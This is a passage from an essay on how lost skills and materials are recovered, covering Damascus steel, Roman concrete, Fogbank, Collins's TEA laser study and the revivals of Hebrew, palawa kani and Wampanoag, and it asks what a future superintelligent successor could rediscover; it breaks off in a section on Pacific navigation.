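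Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby had a rival account that needed no special impurity. They held that slow cooling builds a coarse network of cementite around the crystal grains of the steel, and forging breaks the network into streaks. The argument that followed ran from 1987 on, according to Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven*. If the pattern is only a broken network, heating the steel until the cementite dissolves should destroy the pattern for good. Metallurgists had expected this, according to the encyclopaedia article *Damascus steel*. Verhoeven and Pendray found that they could bring the pattern back by repeatedly heating and cooling the blade. That fits their explanation, because vanadium moves through hot steel far more slowly than carbon does and so stays in place to guide the new cementite.

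Other researchers found carbon nanotubes and cementite wires a few billionths of a metre thick in a seventeenth-century blade. Discover's *Carbon nanotechnology in an 17th century Damascus sword* reports their suggestion that trace metals, including vanadium, helped the tubes form. Both this suggestion and Verhoeven's explanation could be true, since the tubes are much finer than the visible bands.

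Vanadium isn't the only impurity that can produce the pattern. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* describes a present-day smith, Spencer Sandison, who adds niobium instead. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show which impurity a blade contains, but chemical analysis can. The recipe for the ingots may also have varied. The medieval scholar al-Biruni described one recipe in which the maker melted hard and soft iron together.

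### How a change of ore could end a craft

Verhoeven and colleagues think that patterned blades probably came only from ingots made in parts of India where the ore happened to contain the right impurities, such as vanadium. Smiths could know that ingots from a certain merchant made good blades, but they could not have known why, because chemists didn't identify vanadium until the nineteenth century.

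Suppose the mine that supplied the ore for those ingots ran out, and the merchant began buying ingots from another district. They would look and weigh the same, but the smith would follow his father's method exactly and get a plain blade. He would probably blame his fire or his hammering. If this went on for a generation, he would have little reason to teach the method to his son, and if good ore arrived later, nobody would remember how to heat it.

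It is plausible that Damascus steel production ended because suitable ore ran out, but the evidence is indirect. The chemistry shows that the ore mattered but doesn't show that the supply failed. Demand could have fallen first, since firearms were making swords less important and imported European steel was cheap. A series of dated blades with progressively less vanadium and fainter patterns would considerably strengthen the case for ore depletion.

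The last smith couldn't have told anyone about the vanadium, because he didn't know about it, but the evidence remained in the steel. An unnoticed impurity also turned out to matter in making Fogbank, a material for American nuclear warheads. A successor mind with good instruments could find many facts of this kind in our products. It would have more trouble recovering what the smith did know, such as the colour of the metal when he took it out of the fire. Pendray, already an experienced smith, had to work that out by trial.

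### What the finished thing leaves out

A material's composition can also show where it came from. The American Ceramic Society's *Extreme durability in ancient Roman concretes* describes cores that researchers drilled from eleven Roman harbours. Trace elements in every core matched volcanic ash from the Gulf of Naples, including those from Caesarea, in modern Israel, where the harbour needed about 20,000 tonnes of the ash.

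Water is much harder to trace, because some of it evaporates and the rest becomes part of the binder. *An experiment measuring water consumption in Roman hydrophobic mortar (opus signinum)* cites a calculation that a brick-and-mortar structure could need up to 60 percent of its final volume in water. Ancient authors seem to have taken little interest in the amounts, so the experimenters mixed the mortar and measured how much water it took. A successor could run such trials on a huge scale to find which methods work, but the trials would not show which of those methods people used. Even the right method may not give the same material. The *RILEM TC 277-LHS report*, a review of hot-mixed mortars, concludes that many historic mortars are practically impossible to recreate today, because the limestones, kilns and ways of storing lime were different.

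The builders' reasons are even harder to recover. A severe earthquake had damaged Pompeii in 62, and Laurence asks whether builders there chose quicklime because they expected more. They might equally have chosen it because it is lighter to carry than slaked lime, or because their foreman had always used it. The heap would be the same in each case. They may not have known that the concrete could heal, since they would have had to watch a crack for a long time to find out.

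Pompeii preserves some evidence of how the builders organised their work, because the eruption interrupted it. Vaserman and colleagues describe an iron plumb bob with a small goat horn, probably used as a spool for its string, and rows of numerals on the walls, which may have recorded schedules, quantities or costs. On an ordinary job the workers would have taken their tools home and plastered over the numerals. Senseney values the site for its evidence of common and even enslaved workers, whom elite authors seldom described, though we can't learn from the site what those workers thought of the job.

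Some Damascus blades have pale bars across them at regular intervals, like rungs. A metallurgist can section such a blade and work out that the smith cut grooves into it and hammered the surface flat again. The pattern's name, Muhammad's ladder, survives because people kept using it, and no analysis of the steel would recover it.

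## Fogbank: a manufacturing process lost within a generation despite written records

Fogbank is a material used in some American nuclear warheads. Most of the people who made it had retired or changed jobs only a few years before the government needed it again, so some could still be asked how they worked, unlike the smiths who made Damascus steel. Some of the plant's records had also survived. Even so, making usable Fogbank again took from 2000 to 2008.

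Fogbank is the code name of a material whose nature and function are secret. Its institutional history is public, mainly through *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. Production ended in the early 1990s, and the government dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot plant for test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type, the W76. It listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks because the material was hard to make, few records of the process existed, and almost all the staff who knew it had left.

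NNSA planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile it would practise in the pilot plant and consider an easier substitute. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding in 2003 and got some back only in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA cautions that past success at making something is often a poor predictor of whether it can be made again.

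In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across the weapons laboratories and plants, but still finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. The $92 million figure in some accounts counts the substitute twice.

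### A cleaner process and a worse product

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains what had gone wrong. The designers had tried to match the old plant, but its records were vague in places, and some of the new equipment was equivalent but not identical to the old. During Code Blue, the staff changed several parts of the process at once. The product came out right, but they didn't know which change had fixed it.

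The staff who remade Fogbank learned only afterwards that the quality of the final product depended on a certain impurity, which the old process had left in the material. Modern purification removed more of this impurity, which made the product worse. The original makers had set an upper limit on the impurity, as is usual for a contaminant, but no lower limit. The staff now add it deliberately and measure how much is there.

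This goes beyond tacit knowledge such as a baker's feel for dough, because the original makers of Fogbank didn't know that the impurity mattered. Even a retired foreman with a perfect memory might never have mentioned it. The process worked because the old methods happened to leave enough of the impurity behind, much as Damascus smiths depended on trace elements in their ore.

A chemist with a sample of the old material could measure the impurity. But unless she knew what Fogbank had to do, she would have little reason to keep the impurity in a new batch, since a purer material would look like an improvement.

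### How much had NNSA forgotten?

NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says it never lost the recipe, but admits that the departure of experienced staff made rebuilding harder. It also says the new material is at least as good as the original. NNSA was under criticism and had reason to play down a loss, but its account is compatible with most of GAO's, because people can have a recipe and still be unable to make the material.

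Critics of the weapons programme put more of the blame on management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's findings as evidence of poor planning and incompetence. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes from the Los Alamos article that NNSA only needed to give production some emphasis. Both were responding to people who used Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, so how serious the problem was had become a political question.

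GAO notes that the plant's one-year delay in opening almost exactly matches the warhead's one-year delay. Bad management probably explains why the warhead was late, but not why NNSA needed two years of practice to make something it had already made in quantity. Had the plant opened on time, the early batches would probably still have failed, but the staff would have had time to fix them.

Better records would have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that workers at Rocky Flats, a plant now closed, documented every process in detail while making thousands of warhead components, and that the laboratory still uses those documents to make decisions. But however thorough the Fogbank workers had been, they could only have written down what they noticed.

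### Seven laboratories and one laser

Instructions can also fail while the people who wrote them are still at work. The sociologist Harry Collins found this out after he went looking for a master's thesis subject in 1970 and wrote about a group at the University of Essex that was trying to copy a new type of laser (Physics Today, *Q&A*, 2021).

The device was the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, which produces its beam from carbon dioxide at about normal air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built one or were trying to by the summer of 1971. He visited each of them and later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

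Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time. A government laboratory that he calls Grimbledon became the main source of help within Britain. The universities competed with one another and shared much less.

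The informant also had to have built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. Anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Some of the papers were deliberately uninformative. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have succeeded, but too little for others to follow. A later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group decided to build from it, and began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. After the call, the group chose to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

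Even builders who shared freely left things out, because they didn't know which details mattered. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the difficulty used up perhaps six months and £2,000, which a conversation between the British laboratories would have saved.

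People had also wrongly thought that an electrical property of the laser's transformer was insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser depended on it, but only because of his previous experience. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the lasers worked.

The same sociologist describes a longer delay in Collins (2001). Russian physicists had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to match their result. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. For instance, the Russians hung the crystal from a thread that needed a very thin coat of grease, which one of them applied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose.

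Collins distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that scientists may fail to pass on. They conceal some of it, and some they can only show. They may also do something without realising that it is important, and a visitor can pick up the habit without either person noticing. The Fogbank impurity is closest to this last kind, but a visitor could not have picked it up as a habit because it would have meant taking the raw materials and equipment home.

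The laser study is small, and Collins says he chose a field unusually well suited to his argument. He also concedes that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. So although most laboratories learned through personal contact, a good group working on the right problem might have succeeded without it.

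### Can people uninvent something?

The Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this line of thought to nuclear weapons in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995. They argued that designing weapons takes judgement as well as physics, and that designers learn this judgement from older colleagues and from seeing how their designs perform. If those people died without training successors, their knowledge would be lost. Later generations could reinvent the weapons, but only through a learning process similar to the original invention, which would be much harder than people commonly think. MacKenzie and Spinardi were responding to the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in the textbooks.

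The history of later nuclear weapons programmes offers some evidence that building a bomb takes know-how that written records don't capture. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952, which was longer than the wartime American project took, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb. But post-war Britain had much less money and industry to put into the work, so missing know-how can't account for all the extra time.

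An American experiment suggests that newcomers can learn a great deal from texts. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and in 1967 it judged their design credible. However, they didn't have to build the bomb, whereas the Fogbank engineers ran into trouble during production. Laboratory staff also helped the physicists by telling them how the experiments they wanted to run would have turned out.

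Practices also rarely stop completely. The United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, but the laboratories kept working with computer models and other experiments, and GAO describes billions of dollars of refurbishment. So nobody has yet tested what happens when all the designers are gone. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with the loss of its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. If he is right, a country that lost only the know-how would still have much to rebuild from.

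Fogbank supports the modest version of the argument. Remaking the material was harder than NNSA expected, even though the agency still had a pilot plant, a network of working laboratories and plenty of money. But it was far easier than reinventing nuclear weapons, and the staff came to understand the process better than its designers had.

### Rediscovery needs a test

A superintelligent successor could probably rediscover a manufacturing process like Fogbank's. It could measure old samples atom by atom, simulate the chemistry and run thousands of small experiments at once, and it might have found the impurity in an afternoon. The data processing inequality wouldn't prevent this, because each experiment adds new evidence about how matter behaves.

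To learn from those experiments, though, the successor has to be able to tell a good result from a bad one. Suppose a lost process has ten steps, with four plausible ways of doing each, and only one combination works. That makes 4^10, or about a million, combinations. If the only test is whether the finished product is good, an investigator with no other clues will need about half a million trials on average. If she can test each step separately, she needs at most 30, because after three failures at a step the fourth way must be right. With n steps and m ways of doing each, the numbers are

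$$\text{testing only the product: }\frac{m^n+1}{2}\text{ on average}\qquad\text{testing each step: }n(m-1)\text{ at most}$$

Intelligence helps by ruling out options beforehand. If theory eliminates two of the four ways to do each step, a million combinations become 1,024. But if the investigator has no way to test the results, running more trials won't help her. She also has to consider the right option, and at first nobody thought of using a less pure material.

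As with trials of Roman mortar, successfully reproducing the material wouldn't show that the original makers had worked the same way. NNSA's present process differs from the 1980s process because the staff now control something their predecessors left to chance, though this doesn't matter for a warhead.

Even the Fogbank test was indirect, because NNSA couldn't explode a warhead to see whether the new material worked. It checked the material against its design requirements instead. The Navy had preferred Fogbank to the substitute because Fogbank had a record from the years of nuclear testing. Both the requirements and that record came from people who knew what the weapon was for.

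Requirements can also go out of date. When NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, tests showed that one of its original materials didn't work properly under certain conditions. NNSA spent $11 million trying and failing to develop an alternative that met the requirements. But the tests used specifications from the 1960s, for conditions in which the military no longer used the bomb. According to GAO, the military took two years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary, and changing it took two more, until March 2006. NNSA then reused the original material, taking some of it from dismantled bombs.

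A successor working from the same documents would find the requirement, but nobody would be left to say that it no longer mattered, so the successor might put great effort into meeting it.

### Practices that only people can judge

Collins chose the TEA laser partly because it either produces a beam or doesn't. He also studied physicists looking for gravitational waves, who had no such clear test. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected the waves with a large metal bar. Others built similar detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves for it to detect, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress.

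Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between this idea and the laser study. Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that a scientist either has or lacks, but elsewhere he emphasises the role of scientists' agreement in deciding what counts as a successful experiment. The tension is smaller when the result is plain, as it was with the laser, because scientists didn't have to negotiate over whether it could burn a hole in something.

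Many practices that a successor might want to recover have similarly plain tests. A vaccine prevents a disease, a lock resists a thief, and a bridge holds up a lorry. The successor could check these without knowing much about the people who invented them, though testing the vaccine would require living bodies. Even navigators, who carried their skill in memory, could show it by reaching the right island.

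Violins can be tested too, but people have to judge them. In 2010 Claudia Fritz and colleagues asked 21 experienced violinists to compare three new violins with three old Italian ones while wearing dark goggles. The instrument they liked least was a Stradivarius, and most couldn't tell whether their favourite was old or new. The experiment could correct the famous belief that old Italian violins are better because violinists were available. A successor could model their preferences from recordings and reviews, but it would have no violinist to check the model on anything the recordings didn't cover.

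The judges can also be a whole society. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, explains Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society more than to any one of its members. Collins's example is cycling. A machine could learn to balance a bicycle, using its falls to recognize when it had failed. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. A cyclist learns this from the drivers who wave her through or hoot at her.

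Telling a joke, consoling a widow and knowing when a guest should leave are more like riding in traffic. Recordings would give a successor some help with these skills. It could hide the audience's reaction to a comedian, predict where the laughs came, and check its predictions against the tape. This would be a real test, but only for jokes with a recorded audience reaction. If the successor wrote a new joke in the same style, it could estimate whether those people would have laughed, but it could not check the estimate.

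Some practices are hard to check because the test requires a human. A successor would need a child to test a lullaby, even though the result would be almost as clear as a laser's, since the child either falls asleep or doesn't.

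## Hebrew and the Tasmanian languages: what reviving a language brings back

Hebrew returned to everyday speech after a small number of parents and teachers in Palestine began speaking it to children in the 1880s. Nobody had grown up speaking it for well over a thousand years. By 2014 about 10.6 million people spoke Hebrew, some 6.6 million of them as a first language. No other language without native speakers has been revived on anything like this scale. Linguists disagree about whether the revived language is the same as the earlier one.

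### What Hebrew had kept

The people who revived Hebrew had a lot to work with. Besides the Bible, they had the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, and the poems, legal rulings and letters that Jews kept writing in Hebrew long after they stopped using it in daily conversation. Jews also read it aloud every day in prayer. The Hebrew scholar Chaim Rabin estimated that in the early 1880s about half of Jewish men could follow the first five books of the Bible and the daily prayers, and that a fifth could read an ordinary Hebrew book. European Jews were already publishing novels and newspapers in Hebrew. Many people could read and understand the language, but no family spoke it at home.

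The language also lacked words for many things in a modern household. The Bible has about 8,000 different words, with more terms for animal sacrifice than for kitchen items. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist from the Russian Empire who settled in Jerusalem in 1881, coined many of the missing words from old roots. For example, he turned *mila*, "word", into *milon*, "dictionary". The poet Judah Leib Gordon used *hashmal*, the word for a glowing substance in the prophet Ezekiel's vision, to mean electricity.

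Ben-Yehuda and his wife Devora spoke only Hebrew to their son, born in 1882, and tried to keep him from hearing any other language. The son later wrote that he was slow to talk, and that he began on the day his father became furious when he found Devora singing the boy a Russian lullaby. The story may have been embellished over the years, but Devora's difficulty is easy to believe, since nobody had sung her lullabies in Hebrew when she was a child.

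One family could show only that a child could grow up speaking Hebrew. The language spread mainly through schools. In the late 1880s teachers in the new farming villages began teaching all subjects in Hebrew, without translating. They weren't native speakers, and had to settle on words for ordinary things as they taught. Their pupils spoke Hebrew to one another outside class, and some later raised children who heard it from birth. The need for a common language also helped, since immigrants arrived speaking Yiddish, Russian, Arabic and other languages. In a census of 1916 to 1918, about 40 percent of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language.

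### Is it the same language?

The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann (2012), in *Sleeping beauties awake*, describes the revival of Hebrew as the most successful known reclamation of a language, but says that people in Tel Aviv speak a very different language from that of the Bible or the Mishnah. He usually calls this modern language Israeli. In *A New Vision for Israeli Hebrew*, he argues that its two main contributors are Hebrew and Yiddish, the Germanic language that most of the founders grew up speaking. Arabic, Russian, Polish and several other languages contributed less.

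The founders' influence is clearest in pronunciation. Ancient Hebrew had a throat consonant, *ayin*, that Yiddish lacks, and most Israelis today don't pronounce it. As a result, the words for "if" and "with" both sound like *im*, though people still spell them differently. Many Israelis also pronounce *r* at the back of the mouth, as many Yiddish speakers do.

Some everyday phrases in modern Hebrew are translations of Yiddish ones. Israelis greet each other with *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", which matches the Yiddish *vos hert zikh*. Other expressions use Hebrew words that happen to sound like a foreign one. Cholera became *kholi-ra*, from the Hebrew for "bad illness". Zuckermann discusses both kinds of borrowing in *Hybridity versus Revivability* (2009), along with changes in grammar such as word order and tense. Biblical stories usually put the verb before its subject, as in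 the Bible's opening words, *bereshit bara elohim*, "in the beginning created God". Israelis normally put the subject first. Their verbs have a past, a present and a future, whereas biblical verbs, on a common view, mainly distinguish completed from uncompleted actions.

Linguists who stress continuity reply that much of this change had happened before anyone tried to revive Hebrew. The rabbis of the Mishnah already often put the subject first, and their verbs were close to a system of past, present and future. Modern Hebrew also still forms most verbs by fitting a root of three consonants into a set of patterns. From k-t-v, for example, speakers make *katav*, "he wrote", and *hikhtiv*, "he dictated". Yiddish has no equivalent, at least outside its Hebrew loanwords. Israelis treat new words the same way, making *tilfen*, "he telephoned", from the word for telephone. On this view, Hebrew remained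 the same language while taking in foreign sounds and idioms, as English did after the Norman Conquest.

Many of the disputed features fit both accounts. In *Language Revival and Multiple Causation* Zuckermann proposes the Congruence Principle, that a feature is more likely to persist if it exists in more than one of the contributing languages. He illustrates this with a possible mix of 40 percent Hebrew, 40 percent Yiddish and smaller shares of six other languages. The shares add up to 125 percent because several languages can contribute the same feature. Subject-first order is common in the Mishnah, Yiddish and Russian, so it favours neither account. But the verb patterns point to Hebrew, and *ma nishma* points to Yiddish. How a linguist weighs these features depends on what she thinks matters most in a language, which experiments can't settle.

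Zuckermann and Holzman (2014), in *Let my people know!*, argue that treating biblical and modern Hebrew as one language creates a practical problem. Israeli schools aim to teach pupils to understand the Hebrew Bible, but most pupils don't. Zuckermann and Holzman blame the belief that pupils already speak its language. For instance, a child who knows *hashmal* only as electricity will misread Ezekiel without noticing.

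But difficulty reading old texts can't be the whole test, because English speakers need lessons to read *Beowulf*, and few people conclude from this that English has two main parent languages, one of them dead. Unlike Hebrew, English has passed from elders to children without a break. Hebrew does fairly well if resemblance is enough, but if a language must be passed down without a break to remain the same language, no revival can qualify, however good its sources.

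Zuckermann thinks the deeper question is whether anyone can revive a language without mixing in their own mother tongue. Hebrew's revivers couldn't, even with a large body of texts to check their usage against, and people in Tasmania had much less to work with.

### Forty-four word lists

British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century brought disease, killings and deportation, and the island's Aboriginal languages died with the people who spoke them. Fanny Cochrane Smith, whom many accounts call the last native speaker, died in 1905. She had recorded songs on wax cylinders in 1899 and 1903, the only sound recordings of any of the languages.

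The written sources are mostly vocabularies. Bowern (2012), in *The riddle of Tasmanian languages*, counts 44 word lists made between 1777 and 1847, ranging from one word to nearly 1,040. Five have no information about where the words came from, and some mix words from several places. Earlier scholars working from the same lists had found anywhere from one to 12 languages. Bowern used one algorithm to identify the mixed lists and another to group the material by similarity. She arrived at 12 languages in five clusters, but could not show that the clusters were related. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines* gives a range of eight to 16 languages and adds that "we will never really know".

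Word lists don't record conversation, and the only connected text in any of the languages is a sermon by George Augustus Robinson, whom the colonial government later employed to persuade Aboriginal people to leave their land. He preached it on Bruny Island in 1829, after eight weeks there. The sermon is English with each word replaced by a Tasmanian one. In 1972 the linguists Robert Dixon and Terry Crowley looked into reconstructing the languages. Two of Smith's granddaughters could give them five words, one sentence and a short song. Dixon and Crowley found almost no grammar in the records and took the reconstruction no further.

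Tasmanian Aboriginal people took up the work themselves in the early 1990s. At community workshops in 1993 and 1994, they agreed that too little remained of any one language to revive it, but that they could make a single language from the records of them all. They named it palawa kani, which means "Tasmanian Aborigines speak". The Centre points out that the surviving families had likewise come from different parts of the island to form one community.

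### Choosing between spellings

More than twenty Europeans wrote down Tasmanian words, including speakers of various English dialects, a Scot, a Dane and many French. Each spelled the unfamiliar sounds by the habits of his own language. To revive a word, the language team collects every recorded spelling and writes out the sounds each could represent in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for every speech sound. The team then looks for the pronunciation that best accounts for all the spellings, giving more weight to recorders who have proved reliable elsewhere. Having many recorders helps, as having independent lines of scribes does, because a Frenchman and a Scot are unlikely to mishear a word in the same way.

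The team compares meanings too. Some people have used "yah! tahwattya" as a traditional greeting, because Joseph Milligan, a surgeon at the settlement where the government held exiled Tasmanians, translated it that way. But Milligan recorded the second word five times, twice as "woe's me" and in two other places as "cough" and "catarrh". Many people at the settlement were dying of introduced diseases, and the Centre concludes that they were telling him something like "Hello, I'm sick".

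The sounds are harder to check than the meanings. Recorders in 1830 spelled a name for the Hobart area *nib.ber.loon.ne* and *niberlooner*. The Centre reconstructs it as *nipaluna*, without the *r* that both spellings have in the middle. John Taylor, who studied the languages and their place names, argued in 2006 that the team had relied too readily on the sound systems of mainland Australia and had misread the letter *r*. Modern Australians don't pronounce an *r* before a consonant, but many of the recorders did, so they may have written it for a sound they heard.

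In *Reviving the languages of Lutruwita* (Inglis, 2022), Annie Reynolds, who coordinates the language programme, says the records should lead closer to the original sounds than two centuries of speech alongside English would have. She is right that the languages would have changed, but the records were also made by English speakers writing down what they heard, and a living speaker could at least have told the team how to say Hobart.

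Families' memories provide a partial check on the written lists. Over the twentieth century more than thirty Aboriginal people remembered over two hundred words, phrases and scraps of song, many of them duplicates. Some people still sing songs they learned as children, which the Centre recognises as anglicised versions of songs that Europeans wrote down in the 1830s. This is good evidence that the lists and the memories preserve some of the same material. But we can't use the songs to decide between two similar vowels, because the singers grew up speaking English.

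### What the lists left out

At first the revivers expected to borrow much of their grammar from English. Going through the records word by word, they found more grammar than earlier linguists had, including ways of making plurals, word orders unlike English, and suffixes with particular functions, and they have built these into palawa kani. But the known records still lack some basic words, such as a "they" distinct from "he" or "she" and a plural "you". The revivers made these by adding *mapali*, "many", to the singular.

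A eulogy that the Centre's language programme wrote for the 2004 anniversary of a massacre at Risdon Cove includes the line *waranta takara milaythina nara takara*. The English version is "we walk where they once walked". *Takara* is used for both "walk" and "walked", so only the translation has the past tense. The lists are probably too poor to show whether the original speakers marked time on their verbs.

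Inglis reports that by 2022 the team had retrieved at least 1,000 words, not counting the names of people, tribes and places. That is about two-thirds of the general vocabulary that Reynolds thinks the records can yield. An adult native speaker of English typically knows 20,000 words or more. The recorders mostly asked for the names of things, so they learned very little about how people teased a cousin, turned down an invitation or told a long story. An inventive speaker of palawa kani can do all of these, but she has to work out how for herself.

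### What palawa kani is for

The revivers are open about these limits. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019) describes the language as authentic but "not exactly the same as any of" the original Tasmanian languages. They object to the suggestion that they made it up, and historical accuracy isn't their only reason for reviving it. In the Centre's *Language returned to ‘spoken life’* (2023), the language worker Daisy Allan calls it an important part of Palawa culture and says families and children have brought it back into speech. The Centre also sees using the old words as a way to honour the ancestors who spoke them.

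June Sculthorpe, Smith's great-great-granddaughter, told Inglis what the word *pangalina*, an old name for the three stars of Orion's Belt, had meant to her. Smith used to go out when the stars drew level, a sign of warmer weather, and throw ashes towards them in greeting. Sculthorpe spent many hours outside working out when this happened. She later found the word, which is now part of palawa kani.

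A 2018 estimate put the number of palawa kani users between 251 and 500. According to the Royal Society of Tasmania's *palawa kani* (2019), two generations of children had by then learned it from infancy. Anyone may use the place names, but the Centre gives dictionaries and full courses only to Aboriginal people. The Department for Education, Children and Young People's *palawa kani Guide* (2025) says schools can't currently teach it as a curriculum subject, although some in the community want them to. Reynolds told Inglis that only the Aboriginal community can judge whether the language is authentic.

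People in that community who accept the same sources can still want different languages from them, either one shared across the island or one that belongs to a particular place. When the Tasmanian government consulted on place names, three submissions objected to a "contrived" language determining them, according to the Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Issue 4*. Another wanted each name to come from the original language of the local clan. All ten respondents to one question supported using other Tasmanian languages as well. In the north-west, the Circular Head Aboriginal Corporation has begun a separate revival. The corporation found 420 possible translations in historical records and has chosen 50 words as a foundation, with grammar to follow, the National Indigenous Times reports. In June 2026 it received $582,845 over three years, according to the Office for the Arts' *2025–26 Indigenous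 Languages and Arts program grant recipients* (2026).

### Wampanoag: a Bible and some relatives

Wampanoag, an Indigenous language of Massachusetts, had also lost its speakers by the end of the nineteenth century, but it left far better evidence. In 1663 the English minister John Eliot published a complete Bible that he had translated into a closely related dialect with the help of Native speakers. It is an enormous parallel text, and its full sentences let linguists see how the verbs change. Wampanoag people also learned to write, and left deeds, wills and letters.

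Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag woman, started a project to revive the Wampanoag language in 1993 and studied linguistics at MIT for it. Where the documents lacked a word, she could turn to related languages, some of which still have speakers. In 1643 the colonist Roger Williams noted that neighbouring peoples called a dog *anùm*, *ayím*, *arúm* or *alúm*. Wampanoag has the form with *n*. These sounds correspond regularly across the vocabulary, so a linguist who finds a word with that *l* in a related language can work out the Wampanoag form. She can test the rule on words in the documents.

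The method can produce a real word with the wrong meaning. Someone who knew no English could correctly work out from the German *Hund* that English should have a word like *hound*, but would suppose that English speakers use it for every dog. In Tasmania the method is much weaker, because Bowern could not show that the language groups were related and none of the languages has living speakers.

Baird's daughter, born in 2004, became the first native speaker of Wampanoag in more than a century. By one count, in 2014 the language had five native speakers, all children, along with about 15 proficient adults and around 500 learners. The numbers have probably changed since then. Even with a Bible and a family of related languages to draw on, about twenty years of work had produced a handful of fluent speakers. Hebrew had far more readers, and immigrants who needed a common language, whereas Wampanoag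 learners can already speak English with everyone they know.

### Speakers who already had a language

People in many places are attempting something similar. Brennan (2026), in *New data tracks strength and revival of First Nations languages*, reports a survey that found at least 113 Australian languages being revived or strengthened, some of which elders still speak.

The people who revived Hebrew, palawa kani and Wampanoag already had a mother tongue. It influenced the revived language, as Zuckermann says, but it also made the work possible. Devora Ben-Yehuda knew what a lullaby was for before she had one in Hebrew, and nobody had to learn from the Mishnah how to calm a baby or interrupt someone. A successor trained on human text would bring its own bias, since its reconstructions would probably lean towards the languages it had read most.

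The revivers also wanted to speak the languages in their own lives. Baird wanted to talk to her daughter, and Sculthorpe wanted to greet the stars as her family had. A successor could fill the gaps in palawa kani with grammar more plausible than any linguist could devise, and have two programs converse in it. But if Reynolds is right about who can judge the result, nobody could tell the successor whether it had succeeded. How people on Bruny Island pronounced a word in 1829 is still a fact, whoever approves of it. A successor might recover more such facts than the Centre has, but it would have no children who needed the language to talk to their parents.

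## Pacific navigation and the rongorongo script: when the last practitioners matter

Like the Wampanoag, Hawaiians who wanted to repeat their ancestors' voyages to Tahiti had no living experts of their own, but people elsewhere still had much of what they needed. According to the US National Library of Medicine, no Hawaiian had navigated long distances without instruments since the fourteenth century. In the 1970s, a few men in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia, nearly 6,000 kilometres to the west, still navigated this way.

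The people of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, lost their script, rongorongo, in the 1860s. Nobody outside the island had ever used it.

### Finding an island without instruments

A star rises at almost the same point on the horizon every night, though at a different time. Caroline Islands navigators memorise where stars rise and set as a compass with 32 directions. To hold a course, a navigator steers towards a star low on the horizon. When it climbs too high, he switches to the next star that rises in the same place. The Hawaiian navigator Thompson writes in *The Star Compass* that navigators also use the same mental compass to track waves and the flight of birds.

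When clouds cover the sky, the navigator steers by the swells. These are long waves sent out by distant winds, and they keep their direction for days. If he has noted which star point each swell comes from, he can hold the canoe at the same angle to it, partly by feeling how the hull pitches and rolls.

Thompson stresses that a navigator can't find his position from the stars alone. He also has to remember his speed, direction and how long he has been sailing since he left. Caroline Islanders keep this tally with a reference island off to one side of the route, a method called *etak*. The navigator imagines his canoe standing still while the reference island slides backwards along the horizon, from one star point to the next.

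Suppose two islands are 100 miles apart and the reference island lies 50 miles to the side of the halfway point. If L is the length of the route, d the distance of the reference island from it, and x the distance sailed so far, the angle θ between the bow and the reference island is given by

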